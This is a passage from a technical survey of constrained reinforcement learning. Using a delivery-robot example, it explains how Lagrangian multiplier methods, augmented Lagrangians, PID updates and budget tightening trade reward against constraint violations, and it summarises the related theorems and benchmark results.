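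The proof assumes that some policy is strictly feasible, that costs are bounded, and that the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost. The last assumption holds for the robot because its trips are independent. It is doubtful for an agent that spends much of an epoch travelling to the states it will occupy under its new policy. A second version of the theorem instead assumes that epochs are sufficiently long and that the dual function has a particular shape.

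The guarantee on cost is stronger than the original constraint in one respect, because the long-run average cost must meet the limit in every run. This requirement rules out the robot that decides at random on its first day whether to always go fast.

The guarantee on reward depends heavily on $B$. If every fast trip does 1 unit of damage, then $B=0.75$, and with $\eta=1$ the bound allows a loss of 0.28 per trip. If one fast trip in a hundred does 100 units of damage and the rest do none, expected damage is the same, but $B=99.75$ and the bound allows a loss of nearly 5,000 per trip, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Reducing that to 0.1 would require a step size of about 0.00002. With $\eta=1$, the robot would typically go fast until its first accident and then go slow for about 380 trips. It would average about 0.21 damage and 6.8 reward per trip, so it would stay within the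 damage limit without using all of it.

### The monitoring experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran their algorithm on the monitoring problem, where the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$. The run lasted 1,000 epochs of 10 steps, with $\eta=0.5$. A region's multiplier rises when the agent has spent too little time there.

At epoch 989 the multiplier for $R_1$ rose above 1, and the policy in $R_1$ switched at once from always leaving to always staying. Neither behaviour solves the problem, but over all epochs the agent's share of time in $R_1$ averaged a third, as required. The theorem alone would have allowed a much worse result. With this step size it guarantees only about 19% of the time in $R_0$, compared with an optimum of 33%. (This takes $B$ as a bound on the differences for both regions together, which their proof needs when there are several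 constraints.)

They also tried a primal-dual method, which improves the policy by one small step at a time instead of having a trained response ready for each multiplier. It switched between the same behaviours, but slowly. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 epochs, and the policy did not change until about epoch 390,000, because the method had to relearn the behaviour.

A larger experiment put the agent in a square with four regions that it had to monitor for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. After a million training iterations, the researchers ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and it met all four requirements every time. This result supports the claim about staying within limits, although the targets add up to only half the agent's time. It doesn't test how much reward the agent gives up, because the reward was zero everywhere.

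### Averaging the policies instead of switching

The switching never settles on a single policy that the designer can use on its own. Whenever training stops, the robot has a policy that always goes fast or always goes slow. The average of the policies it has used does better, since going fast in one round out of every four averages out to going fast with probability 1/4.

Zahavy and colleagues' method outputs this average. It treats learning as a game between a policy player, which solves a scalar-reward problem each round, and a cost player, which sets the next round's reward based on the earlier policies. The method works for any goal that amounts to minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure, and for a constrained MDP the changing reward is $r-\lambda_k c$. A player's average regret is how far it falls short, per round, of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The averaged policy's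 distance from the optimum is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, which typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds.

This works only if the multiplier changes gradually. Zahavy and colleagues note that a cost player who always made the best immediate response would have no finite choice against some policies. For the robot, any policy over budget would send the multiplier to infinity.

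It also matters what the designer averages. Zahavy and colleagues average occupancy measures, whereas Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write their version as an average of the policies themselves. If we take that to mean averaging action probabilities, it fails in the monitoring problem. To spend a third of its time in each of $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$, the agent has to use the policy that favours $R_0$ two thirds of the time, and the policies that settle in $R_1$ and $R_2$ a sixth of the time each. Only one of the three policies stays in $R_1$, so under the averaged action probabilities the agent stays there with probability 1/6. It then spends 27% of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$ and misses both targets. Averaging the occupancy measures gives the correct probability of 1/2, because it accounts for how much more time the policy that stays in $R_1$ spends there.

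This calculation is easy for three states. With neural networks, the designer may have to store every past network and pick one at random, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical. Their algorithm stores only one network and the current multipliers. It also uses the allowance more evenly. After settling into its cycle, the robot that switches never goes fast more than once in a four-trip day, while the averaged robot sometimes does.

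The policy may also converge if it changes slowly and the multiplier changes fast. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates a problem with one state and two actions whose optimal policy uses each action half the time. The policy converges to this mixture when its step sizes shrink like $1/k$ and the multiplier's like $1/\sqrt k$, but it keeps oscillating between its extremes when he swaps the two. He observes that nearly all papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slow one. The primal-dual run on the monitoring problem did so too, with a multiplier step a tenth the size of the policy step, and it oscillated. But Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the faster multiplier he recommends, and even his successful run converged slowly enough to worry him.

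### Limits that must hold from every state

A moving multiplier controls the long-run average, so damage in some states can still exceed the limit. In the earlier example, where the street is closed on three mornings in four, the robot keeps to an average of 0.25 damage per morning by doing 1 unit of damage whenever the street is open. An owner who wants the limit to hold on those mornings too needs a separate limit for each state, each with its own multiplier.

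With a large or continuous set of states, nobody can adjust the multipliers one by one. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, therefore train a neural network to output a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for any state $s$. They want robots to succeed at a task with as little effort as possible, so they minimise effort subject to a floor on task reward. One of their examples is walking, where a robot could reach a target speed on average by alternating between too fast and too slow. With reward to maximise and cost to limit, their problem becomes

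$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\min_{\lambda(s)\ge 0}\;\mathbb E_a\big[\,Q_r(s,a)-\lambda(s)\,(Q_c(s,a)-d)\,\big]\Big].$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ and $Q_c(s,a)$ are the expected discounted reward and cost from state $s$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The method assumes that similar states need similar multipliers, so the network can supply a multiplier for a state that did not appear in training. The network also estimates the future reward and cost.

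Multipliers can grow very large early in training, when the policy breaks most of the limits, and this makes learning unstable. Bohez and colleagues therefore rescale the sum into a weighted average of the two terms. They also point out that in some states the policy can't meet a fixed limit. A pendulum that has to swing itself upright, for example, can't earn the reward for being upright while it is still swinging up, so the limit may have to vary with the state.

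The network's multipliers depend only on the current state, with no memory of earlier ones. The delivery robot has a single state, so it would get a single multiplier, and fast and slow would still tie at $\lambda=4$. Limits on individual states can also make memory necessary where an average limit did not.

An example from Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adapted here to the robot, shows why. The robot starts at a hospital or a warehouse with equal probability, and both routes lead to the same yard. Crossing the yard fast earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, while crossing slowly earns nothing and does none. The limit on expected damage is 0 from the hospital onwards and 1 from the warehouse or the yard onwards. A policy that depends only on the current state must always cross slowly and earn 0, because it treats the yard the same way wherever the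 robot started. A robot that remembers its starting point can cross fast after the warehouse and slowly after the hospital, which earns $\gamma/2$ on average, or 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9.

If the update in each state uses only that state's own multiplier, as in the formula above, the multiplier at the hospital can grow forever without effect, because the robot has no choice to make there. The yard's own limit allows a fast crossing. The robot needs a large penalty for damage in the yard if it came from the hospital and a small one if it came from the warehouse. Szepesvári had similarly remarked that a policy might need memory to avoid losing too much performance under the extra constraints in the method of Bohez and colleagues.

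Gan and Mandal limit the expected discounted cost of everything that follows, after every history the policy might produce. Finding an approximately optimal memoryless policy under such limits is NP-hard, even if the policy may break each limit slightly. Policies with memory are easier to find. For each state, Gan and Mandal compute which pairs of future reward and future cost are attainable without breaking any later limit. The policy keeps one such pair as its target. At each step it chooses an action and a new target for each state it might reach next, so that the averages add up to the old target. It needs to remember only two numbers, however long the run. The method runs in polynomial time and gets within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward, breaking each limit by at most a chosen $\delta$. Like McMahan's method, which tracks the remaining budget, it does not use multipliers.

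A limit that must hold after every history also rules out the robot's schedule of going fast on every fourth trip. With $\gamma=0.9$, the owner's limit corresponds to a discounted budget of 2.5. Just before a fast trip, the schedule's expected discounted damage is $1/(1-0.9^4)$, or about 2.9, while that of a robot that tosses a coin on each trip is always exactly 2.5. The schedule satisfies a limit on the long-run average but breaks one that must hold from every moment onwards, so a designer who needs the latter can't simply use the moving multiplier.

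Some applications need a limit on each step. Gan and Mandal distinguish their problem from such work, which includes Lagrangian methods for limits on the expected cost at each time and methods that keep the agent within a set of safe states. If the cost of each action is known, a limit on every step is just a list of forbidden actions. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) considers the harder case in which the agent must discover the costs. It replaces the multipliers, which have no upper bound, with an opponent that picks from a finite set of options. The rewards then stay bounded, and the learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy, although the agent inevitably breaks some limits while it learns.

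### Limits on each single run

The limits on expected cost do not rule out a disaster. Suppose the robot makes four trips a day and may do 1 unit of damage per day on average, or 0.25 per trip. It goes fast once a day and earns 28. The table compares two kinds of fast trip with the same expected damage.

| Damage per day | Each fast trip does 1 unit | One fast trip in 100 does 100 units |
|---|---|---|
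| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of more than 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Average excess above 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Largest possible | 1 | 100 |

Both robots meet the owner's limit on average damage, but one occasionally does a hundred times the daily allowance. An average limit makes heavy damage rare but sets no maximum. A limit of 1 allows damage of $M$ units with probability $1/M$, so it permits 10,000 units on one day in 10,000. Limiting the expected damage from each state doesn't set a maximum either, because the expected damage of a fast trip is 1 when the robot sets off.

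*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the agent only when a run's total cost exceeds a cap. It proves that with an infinite penalty, the optimal policy of this enlarged problem achieves the highest reward among policies that keep every run within the cap.

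For the robot that does exactly 1 unit of damage per fast trip, a cap of 1 per day means one fast trip, and a finite penalty is enough to enforce it. If the penalty is $\lambda$ for each unit above the cap, a second fast trip gains 4 and loses $\lambda$, so any penalty above 4 prevents it. With a penalty of 100, the robot still earns 28. When the designer instead applied a penalty of 100 to every unit of damage, the robot never went fast and earned 24. The record of past damage lets the robot use its allowance without a penalty. Without any memory, a robot that sometimes goes fast could do so twice in a day, so it would have to go slow on every trip to be safe. Jiang and colleagues make the general point that a policy that ignores the cost so far may not be able to respect a limit on each run.

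For the robot with rare accidents, any cap below 100 rules out fast trips. An owner who finds that too strict might accept a 1% chance of exceeding the cap. Jiang and colleagues give a penalty large enough to guarantee the 1% limit, but here it is 1,600, and the robot then never goes fast. It would earn 24, although one fast trip a day earns 28 and satisfies the limit. They also prove sharper results for other penalties. With a penalty proportional to the excess, the optimal policy is also optimal for some limit on the average excess. But the penalty determines that limit, and the owner may want one that no penalty produces. At a penalty of about 4 per unit, this robot again jumps from going fast all day to never going fast.

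A fixed penalty for every run that exceeds the cap, however large the excess, corresponds to a limit on the chance of exceeding it. If this penalty is between 408 and 412, the robot goes fast on its first trip and slowly on the other three, unless it has an accident on the first. In that case it goes fast on the other three as well, because further damage adds nothing to the penalty. This policy is optimal for a 1% limit on the chance of exceeding the cap, so the problem is the limit rather than the penalty. An owner who also cares about the size of an accident shouldn't limit only its probability.

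### Whether the larger state rescues the reduction

These constructions support a good case for scalar reward. Suppose the state includes the multiplier, the update rule is part of the environment, and the reward is $r-\lambda(c-d)$. (The term $\lambda d$ made no difference while $\lambda$ was fixed, but it can matter once the agent's actions change $\lambda$.) This reward is a single fixed function of the larger state and the action. Under the assumptions of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, every policy that maximises its long-run average also respects the limit and comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the constrained optimum. No reward on the original state could guarantee this for the robot. A policy that keeps overspending drives the multiplier, and so the penalties, up without bound. The inequality for $-\lambda_kx_k$ above uses only the update rule, so it holds for every policy, and none can gain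 more than $\eta B^2/2$ from the penalty term.

This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results, which apply to rewards on the original states and actions. Szepesvári specifies that constrained MDPs can't become MDPs "with identical state-action spaces". Zahavy and colleagues proved one of those results, but they can still argue that reward is enough for convex goals because their agent's reward function changes from round to round.

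Vamplew and colleagues could reply that the second objective has only moved into the state, and that if the record of damage stopped updating, the robot would go back to always going fast or always going slow. This is true, but I think it is a weak objection by itself, because a model's state should contain whatever the goal depends on. If the owner cares about the day's total damage, leaving it out of the state was a modelling mistake, and a reward that depends on it is an ordinary reward. For limits on a single run, the larger state seems to me to justify the reduction, provided a large finite penalty can replace an absolute prohibition.

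The objection is much stronger when the constraint is a limit on expected cost, as the report first defined it. The agent's memory can hold only what has happened in its own run, whereas an expectation also covers runs that didn't happen. The moving multiplier avoids this problem by replacing the average over possible runs with the average over a long series of trips, which changes the goal. A robot that decides at random on its first day whether to go fast for the rest of its life meets the original limit, but the reward on the larger state ranks it below every robot that keeps to the limit in each run. Most owners would probably prefer that ranking, although it differs from the one implied by the limit they specified.

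If the robot only ever makes one trip, it has no earlier trips to record, so the larger state doesn't help and no reward can single out the right policy. If the owner sends out a thousand such robots one after another, a shared multiplier can again make one in four of them go fast. The reduction then works for the fleet, whose history includes all the earlier trips, though each robot only receives a penalty for damage and maximizes its reward given that penalty.

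## Limiting violations while the multipliers adapt

The delivery robot's owner doesn't know at first that the right multiplier is 4. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever the robot exceeds her limit, the robot has to do some excess damage for $\lambda$ to get there. We can calculate how much. If we leave out the floor at zero, the multiplier always equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the excess damage so far. Rearranging this for $K$ trips, with $c_k$ as the damage on trip $k$, gives

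$$\sum_{k}(c_k-0.25)=\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta}.$$

The cumulative violation equals the rise in the multiplier divided by the step size. With $\eta=1$, each fast trip raises $\lambda$ by 0.75, so the robot makes six fast trips and does 4.5 units of excess damage before its first slow trip. With $\eta=0.1$, it makes 54 fast trips and does 40.5 units of excess damage.

The robot never makes up for this excess. Once $\lambda$ is near 4, it stays there, so total damage remains about 4 units above the allowance with $\eta=1$ and about 40 units above it with $\eta=0.1$. The long-run average still meets the limit in both cases, because the excess per trip shrinks towards zero as the number of trips grows.

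With a floor at zero on $\lambda$, the formula becomes an upper bound, because the floor can only discard credit from cautious trips. A ceiling is more dangerous. If the owner caps $\lambda$ at 3, the robot goes fast forever. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) therefore requires the cap to be above $\lambda^*$. The owner knows that $\lambda^*$ is at most 16, so 16 is a safe cap.

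She could also start $\lambda$ at 16. With $\eta=1$, the robot would go slow on its first 48 trips while $\lambda$ falls to 4. It would leave 12 units of her damage allowance unused and earn 48 less reward than the constrained optimum. With $\eta=0.1$, the slow phase would last 480 trips and the robot would earn 480 less. A high starting multiplier therefore replaces excess damage with lost deliveries, and a small step size increases whichever of the two occurs.

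The formula uses measured damage. If the robot's sensors miss a fifth of the damage, $\lambda$ settles when measured damage averages 0.25 and true damage averages 0.3125. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) describes this kind of problem, in which a neural network's cost estimates were biased enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. The paper addresses it by updating the multiplier using the actual cost of each training episode.

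### Why the policy and multiplier oscillate

So far a larger step size looks better. With $\eta=10$, the robot goes fast once, then slow twice, and from then on goes fast on every fourth trip. Its total excess never goes above 1 unit. But this robot switches to the best policy for the new multiplier immediately, whereas most learning algorithms change the policy gradually.

Let $p$ be the robot's probability of going fast. The Lagrangian changes by $4-\lambda$ for each unit of $p$, so a gradual learner with step size $\alpha$ follows

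$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\alpha\,(4-\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,(p_k-0.25),$$

with $p$ kept between 0 and 1. (This version uses expected damage, which is $p$, to leave out random noise.) The multiplier keeps rising for as long as $p$ is above a quarter. When $p$ finally reaches a quarter, $\lambda$ is at its highest, so $p$ continues to fall and overshoots. The same thing then happens in the other direction.

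We can check that the overshoots don't die out. Until $p$ or $\lambda$ reaches one of its limits, the quantity

$$\frac{(p_k-0.25)^2}{\alpha}+\frac{(\lambda_k-4)^2}{\eta}$$

grows by a factor of $1+\alpha\eta$ at every step. Unless they start exactly at the solution, the policy and multiplier therefore spiral slowly away from it.

Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and $\eta=1$, and the robot starts out always going fast, with $\lambda=0$. The multiplier passes 4 after six trips, as before, but $p$ has barely begun to fall. The multiplier peaks at about 12.1 after 22 trips, so by then the robot has done about 12.1 units of excess damage, nearly three times as much as the robot that responds immediately. It then stops going fast for about 30 trips. After that, $p$ keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.54. A cycle without interruptions takes roughly $2\pi/\sqrt{\alpha\eta}$ trips, so smaller steps slow the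 swings but don't make them die out.

### Whether the policy or the multiplier should move slowly

In Szepesvári's simulation in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the policy converged only when it changed more slowly than the multiplier, because the faster variable has time to reach its best response to the slower one.

If the multiplier is slow, the policy responds fully to the current $\lambda$. The two-speed robot then drives either always fast or always slow, so $\lambda$ can approach 4 while the policy keeps jumping between the two. If the policy is slow, the multiplier responds fully to $p$. When $p$ is above a quarter, the multiplier becomes very large and the robot reduces $p$. When $p$ is below a quarter, the multiplier falls to zero and the robot increases $p$, so $p$ settles at a quarter.

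Szepesvári motivates the method with Danskin's theorem. If the multiplier always takes the value that minimizes the Lagrangian, one can differentiate that minimum with respect to the policy as if the multiplier were fixed. He admits that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, since it needs the multiplier to stay finite and vary smoothly with the policy, and here it jumps between zero and infinity. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) calls such a response "bang-bang" and replaces it with one that avoids the jump.

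Most researchers still update the multiplier slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels*, for example, reports that its multiplier update is stable if the learning rate is low enough. One reason is that a fast multiplier reacts strongly to a single unlucky episode. Another is that the policy's best response doesn't always jump as the multiplier changes. For the robot with a speed dial, the best setting is $2/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is at least 2, so as a slow multiplier converges to 4, the dial converges to its correct setting of 1/2. Szepesvári's objection is strongest for problems with ties, like that of the two-speed robot.

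But even when a slow multiplier converges, it has to rise from zero to 4, so the robot with the dial still does $4/\eta$ units of excess damage in total, or 40 units with $\eta=0.1$.

### How guarantees count violations

A guarantee of small violations may allow a cautious trip to offset a damaging one. The cumulative violation above allows this, because a slow trip contributes $-0.25$. A stricter measure sums $\max(0,\,J_c(\pi_k)-d)$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy on trip or episode $k$, so a trip under the limit counts as zero.

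The table compares these measures over 1,000 trips for three robots that switch immediately between fast and slow, and for one that goes fast with probability 1/4 on every trip.

| Robot | Fast trips | Violation with cancellation | Violation without cancellation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_0=0$, $\eta=1$ | 254 | 4 | 190.5 | 7.016 |
| $\lambda_0=0$, $\eta=0.1$ | 290 | 40 | 217.5 | 7.16 |
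| $\lambda_0=16$, $\eta=1$ | 238 | $-12$ | 178.5 | 6.952 |
| Fast with probability 1/4 | 250 on average | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The robot that starts with $\lambda=16$ uses less than its allowance overall, but on the stricter measure, without cancellation, its violation is almost as large as the others' and continues to grow in proportion to the number of trips. The robot that goes fast at random has no violation on either measure, although each of its fast trips does as much damage as any other robot's. Both measures use the policy's expected cost, so neither counts costs that exceed it by chance.

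Cancellation suits a limit on a shared total, such as a repair budget, much better than a limit meant to protect anyone the robot meets on a given trip.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) made this distinction central to the theory of learning under constraints. The agent acts over $K$ episodes of fixed length without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs in advance. It estimates them from experience and is optimistic where it is uncertain, so it tries options that might turn out to be good. The paper measures both the total violation and the regret, which is the total shortfall in reward compared with the constrained optimum.

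Efroni and colleagues analyse four algorithms. Two of them solve a constrained linear program in every episode, and their regret and violation provably grow at most like $\sqrt K$, even without cancellation. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles the bound on total violation and halves the bound on average violation. The other two use multipliers and need less computation because they only solve or evaluate ordinary MDPs. Their bounds also grow like $\sqrt K$ but allow cancellation. Efroni and colleagues left open whether methods based on multipliers could do better.

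### Removing the cancellation

The first positive answer came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They use the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual linear one. For the robot, the policy in each round maximises

$$6+4p-\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(p-0.25)\}\Big)^2,$$

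and the multiplier then updates as before. The curved penalty makes a probability between 0 and 1 the unique best response when $\lambda$ is near 4. With $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0$ at the start, the robot always goes fast for five trips, goes fast with probability 1/2 on the sixth, and settles at exactly 1/4 from the seventh trip on. Its total expected excess is 4 units with or without cancellation, however long it runs. With $\eta=16$, the total is only 0.25.

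That calculation assumes that the robot knows the expected damage of each speed. When the robot has to learn this, the 2023 algorithm still has $\sqrt K$ bounds without cancellation, but it must be given a strictly feasible policy and a lower bound on that policy's margin. Before exploring, it runs this policy for a number of episodes that can grow with the inverse square of the margin. Müller and colleagues think such a policy is often available, and give the example of a race car that stays on the track by driving very slowly.

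The squared term depends on the square of an expected total, so no reward for individual steps can reproduce it, and the policy update is no longer an ordinary MDP. The algorithm therefore uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the curved objective with a series of linear approximations. Each approximation is a scalar-reward problem that dynamic programming can solve, but no single one of these rewards represents the full objective.

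A year later, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave a guarantee without cancellation for a primal-dual method, which makes only one small policy update per episode. The method adds two terms to the Lagrangian, each with a small weight $\tau$. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other makes the multiplier decay slightly at each step. Together, the two terms damp the oscillation if the steps are small enough.

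Damping shifts the equilibrium to a point where the constraint is still violated, because a continuing violation has to offset the multiplier's decay. For the robot, this violation is about $4\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$, the robot settles on going fast about 29% of the time, which is over its limit. The theorem therefore uses a smaller $\tau$ when more episodes are planned.

The resulting bound grows like $K^{0.93}$, which is slower than $K$, so the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size tends to zero. But halving the bound on average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, rather than the four times as many needed under a $\sqrt K$ bound. Müller and colleagues say their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the problem, but the step size and the cap on the multiplier in their theorem both depend on the margin of a strictly feasible policy. A designer who follows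 the theorem would need at least an estimate of that margin.

They also ran simulations on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high rewards tended to come with high costs. They tried six settings of each algorithm and averaged the best over five runs. The ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the constraint throughout, while the damped version settled down. Changing the ordinary method's step size changed the frequency of its oscillations but not their size. They chose the settings by hand because the benefit would have taken many episodes to appear with the theorem's values.

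*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reduced the primal-dual bound to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors and still without cancellation. In each episode, its algorithm sets each multiplier to zero if the current policy meets the corresponding constraint under an optimistic estimate, and otherwise to a fixed maximum. The policy changes gradually. This is close to Szepesvári's recommendation that the multiplier respond fully while the policy moves slowly.

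### Guarantees for the last policy

If all the learning happens in a simulator, violations during training do no harm, and the designer mainly needs to know whether the final policy is good. A guarantee about the average of all the policies doesn't establish that. When the ordinary primal-dual robot stops training, its probability of going fast may be anywhere between 0 and 0.54.

Ding and colleagues proved in 2023 that the last policy converges to a constrained optimum under two methods that update the policy and multiplier at the same speed. One uses damping similar to that of the 2024 algorithm. The other uses optimistic gradients, which predict the next gradient from the last two, and its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Müller and colleagues extended the damped method to several constraints in 2024. Their result for a known model requires a number of steps proportional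 to $1/\epsilon^{10}$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so it is more useful for showing that convergence is possible than for planning training.

Newer analyses improve on such rates in particular settings. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that the dual function's distance from its optimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, if each round solves its inner problem more accurately than the last. The squared violation is at most a constant multiple of that distance, so the violation shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a damped dual function instead.

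According to *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), most guarantees for primal-dual methods still concern averages or allow cancellation. The paper also notes that a guarantee for the last policy covers the policy the designer deploys, but not what happened during learning. A robot with such a guarantee could still break many windows before its policy converges.

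### Tightening the budget

A designer can compensate for the initial excess by aiming below the real limit. Suppose the owner gives the learning algorithm a limit of $0.25-\kappa$. The total damage above her real limit is then

$$\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta}-\kappa K.$$

With $\lambda_0=0$, $\eta=1$ and $\kappa=0.05$, the robot offsets its early excess after roughly 80 to 100 trips. With $\eta=0.1$, this takes about 800 trips. The tighter limit lowers reward by 0.2 per trip, because each unit of budget adds $\lambda^*=4$ to the reward.

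If the owner plans 1,000 trips and uses $\eta=1$, a $\kappa$ of about 0.005 is enough and lowers the reward by only 0.02 per trip. But to choose that value, she would need to know roughly how high $\lambda$ will go. She only knows that $\lambda^*$ is at most 16, so she has to set $\kappa$ a little above 0.016. For a run of 50 trips, she would need a $\kappa$ of more than 0.32, which is impossible because even a robot that always goes slow is only 0.25 below the limit. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) states the general condition that the tightening must be smaller than the margin of a strictly feasible policy, and that the violation reaches zero only when training is long enough.

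*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses tightening to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best reward with no violation. The number of samples grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ for the best earlier method. The title could mislead someone who wants safe learning, because the zero-violation claim applies to the average over the run that the algorithm returns. The algorithm also takes the margin as an input and assumes a generative model, which returns a reward and a next state for any chosen state and action. A simulator can do that, but a real robot has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

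The same idea works when an agent learns from existing data. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that tightening the constraints by $\kappa$ lowers the best achievable reward by at most an amount proportional to $\kappa$ divided by the margin. It also argues that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation from such data unless a strictly feasible policy exists.

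In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) build the margin into the penalty. They replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty factor, so there is no wait for $\lambda$ to rise. Above the limit, the penalty grows with the excess. Below it, a shrinking bonus encourages the agent to stay clear of the limit. They state that any factor of at least $\lambda^*$ leads to a solution of the constrained problem. The robot is a counterexample if the bonus fades slowly. With a factor of 16 and their smoothing parameter set to 1, the bonus outweighs the value of fast trips, so the robot never goes fast. With the parameter at 0.01, it goes fast 23.6% of the time, as if the owner had tightened her limit by 0.014.

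A stricter goal is to keep every policy within budget from the first episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) achieves this with high probability if the designer already has a safe policy and knows an upper bound on its cost that is below the limit. The algorithm considers only policies whose cost is within the limit even when estimated pessimistically. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes a similar assumption, on the grounds that applications often have a "do-nothing" policy.

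For the robot, going slow is the known safe policy. If the owner knows only that a fast trip does at most 10 units of damage on average, the robot can go fast on 2.5% of trips from the start, or about 25 trips in 1,000. As it gathers evidence that fast trips do about 1 unit of damage each, it can raise the share towards a quarter. Without any such prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that damage stays within the limit from the start, because, as Müller and colleagues observe, an agent can't know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once.

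### Experiments in control and robotics

The theory mostly covers small problems in which the algorithm can store a number for every state. For neural networks, the evidence comes from benchmarks. An early one was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring whether agents respect constraints while they train. The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and tested several algorithms as baselines for later work.

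Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used control theory to reduce the oscillations. The ordinary multiplier update reacts only to the accumulated error. They added terms for the current error and the rate at which the error is changing, which turns the update into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and reported the best results on Safety Gym up to that time.

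The gradual robot example shows why including the current error helps. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\eta=1$ unchanged, adding 20 times the latest excess to the multiplier puts $\lambda$ well above 4 after a single trip, so the robot starts to slow down at once. Total excess peaks at about 4.3 units instead of 12.1, and $p$ settles at a quarter. PID control removes most of the overshoot, but the final total is still 4 units, because once the error is zero, only the accumulated excess can hold the multiplier at $\lambda^*=4$.

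*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated term grows quickly when the constraint is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, so it replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives old errors less and less weight. This would work poorly for the two-speed robot. The average returns to zero when the violation does, so $\lambda$ can stay at 4 only if the violation is permanent. If the proportional and integral gains add up to 40, that violation is 0.1 per trip.

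The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found that methods based on multipliers generally had the best safety performance among those it compared, but they had trouble learning to earn reward with robot arms.

Later comparisons have paid more attention to tuning. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the trade-off between reward and cost on a range of safety tasks and found that performance was highly sensitive to the multiplier. *CSPO* (2026) varied the starting multiplier and its learning rate on navigation and locomotion tasks. The learning rate strongly affected the stability of PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a popular policy-gradient algorithm, and the cost oscillated more than with the paper's own method. The paper's method remained stable, but a high starting multiplier lowered its returns and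 left part of the budget unused throughout training.

PID control has its own settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied one of them, the derivative gain (the weight on the rate of change), in two simulated driving tasks.

| Task | Derivative gain | Violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | 1 | 50.55% | 35.28 |
| CarPush | 0.1 | 66.00% | 46.81 |
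| CarPush | 0.01 | 67.28% | 34.67 |
| CarPush | 0.001 | 99.80% | 121.45 |
| CarButton | 1 | 99.88% | 114.33 |
| CarButton | 0.1 | 99.80% | 68.29 |
| CarButton | 0.01 | 99.88% | 89.72 |

The best gain depends on the task and the measure. On CarPush, a gain of 1 has the lowest violation rate, but 0.01 has a slightly lower average cost. On CarButton, the agent violates the constraint almost all the time at every gain tested, and the gain mainly affects the size of the violations. *LOCU* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with several constraints at once, where only a narrow range of PID settings kept the cost reasonably steady near the budget.

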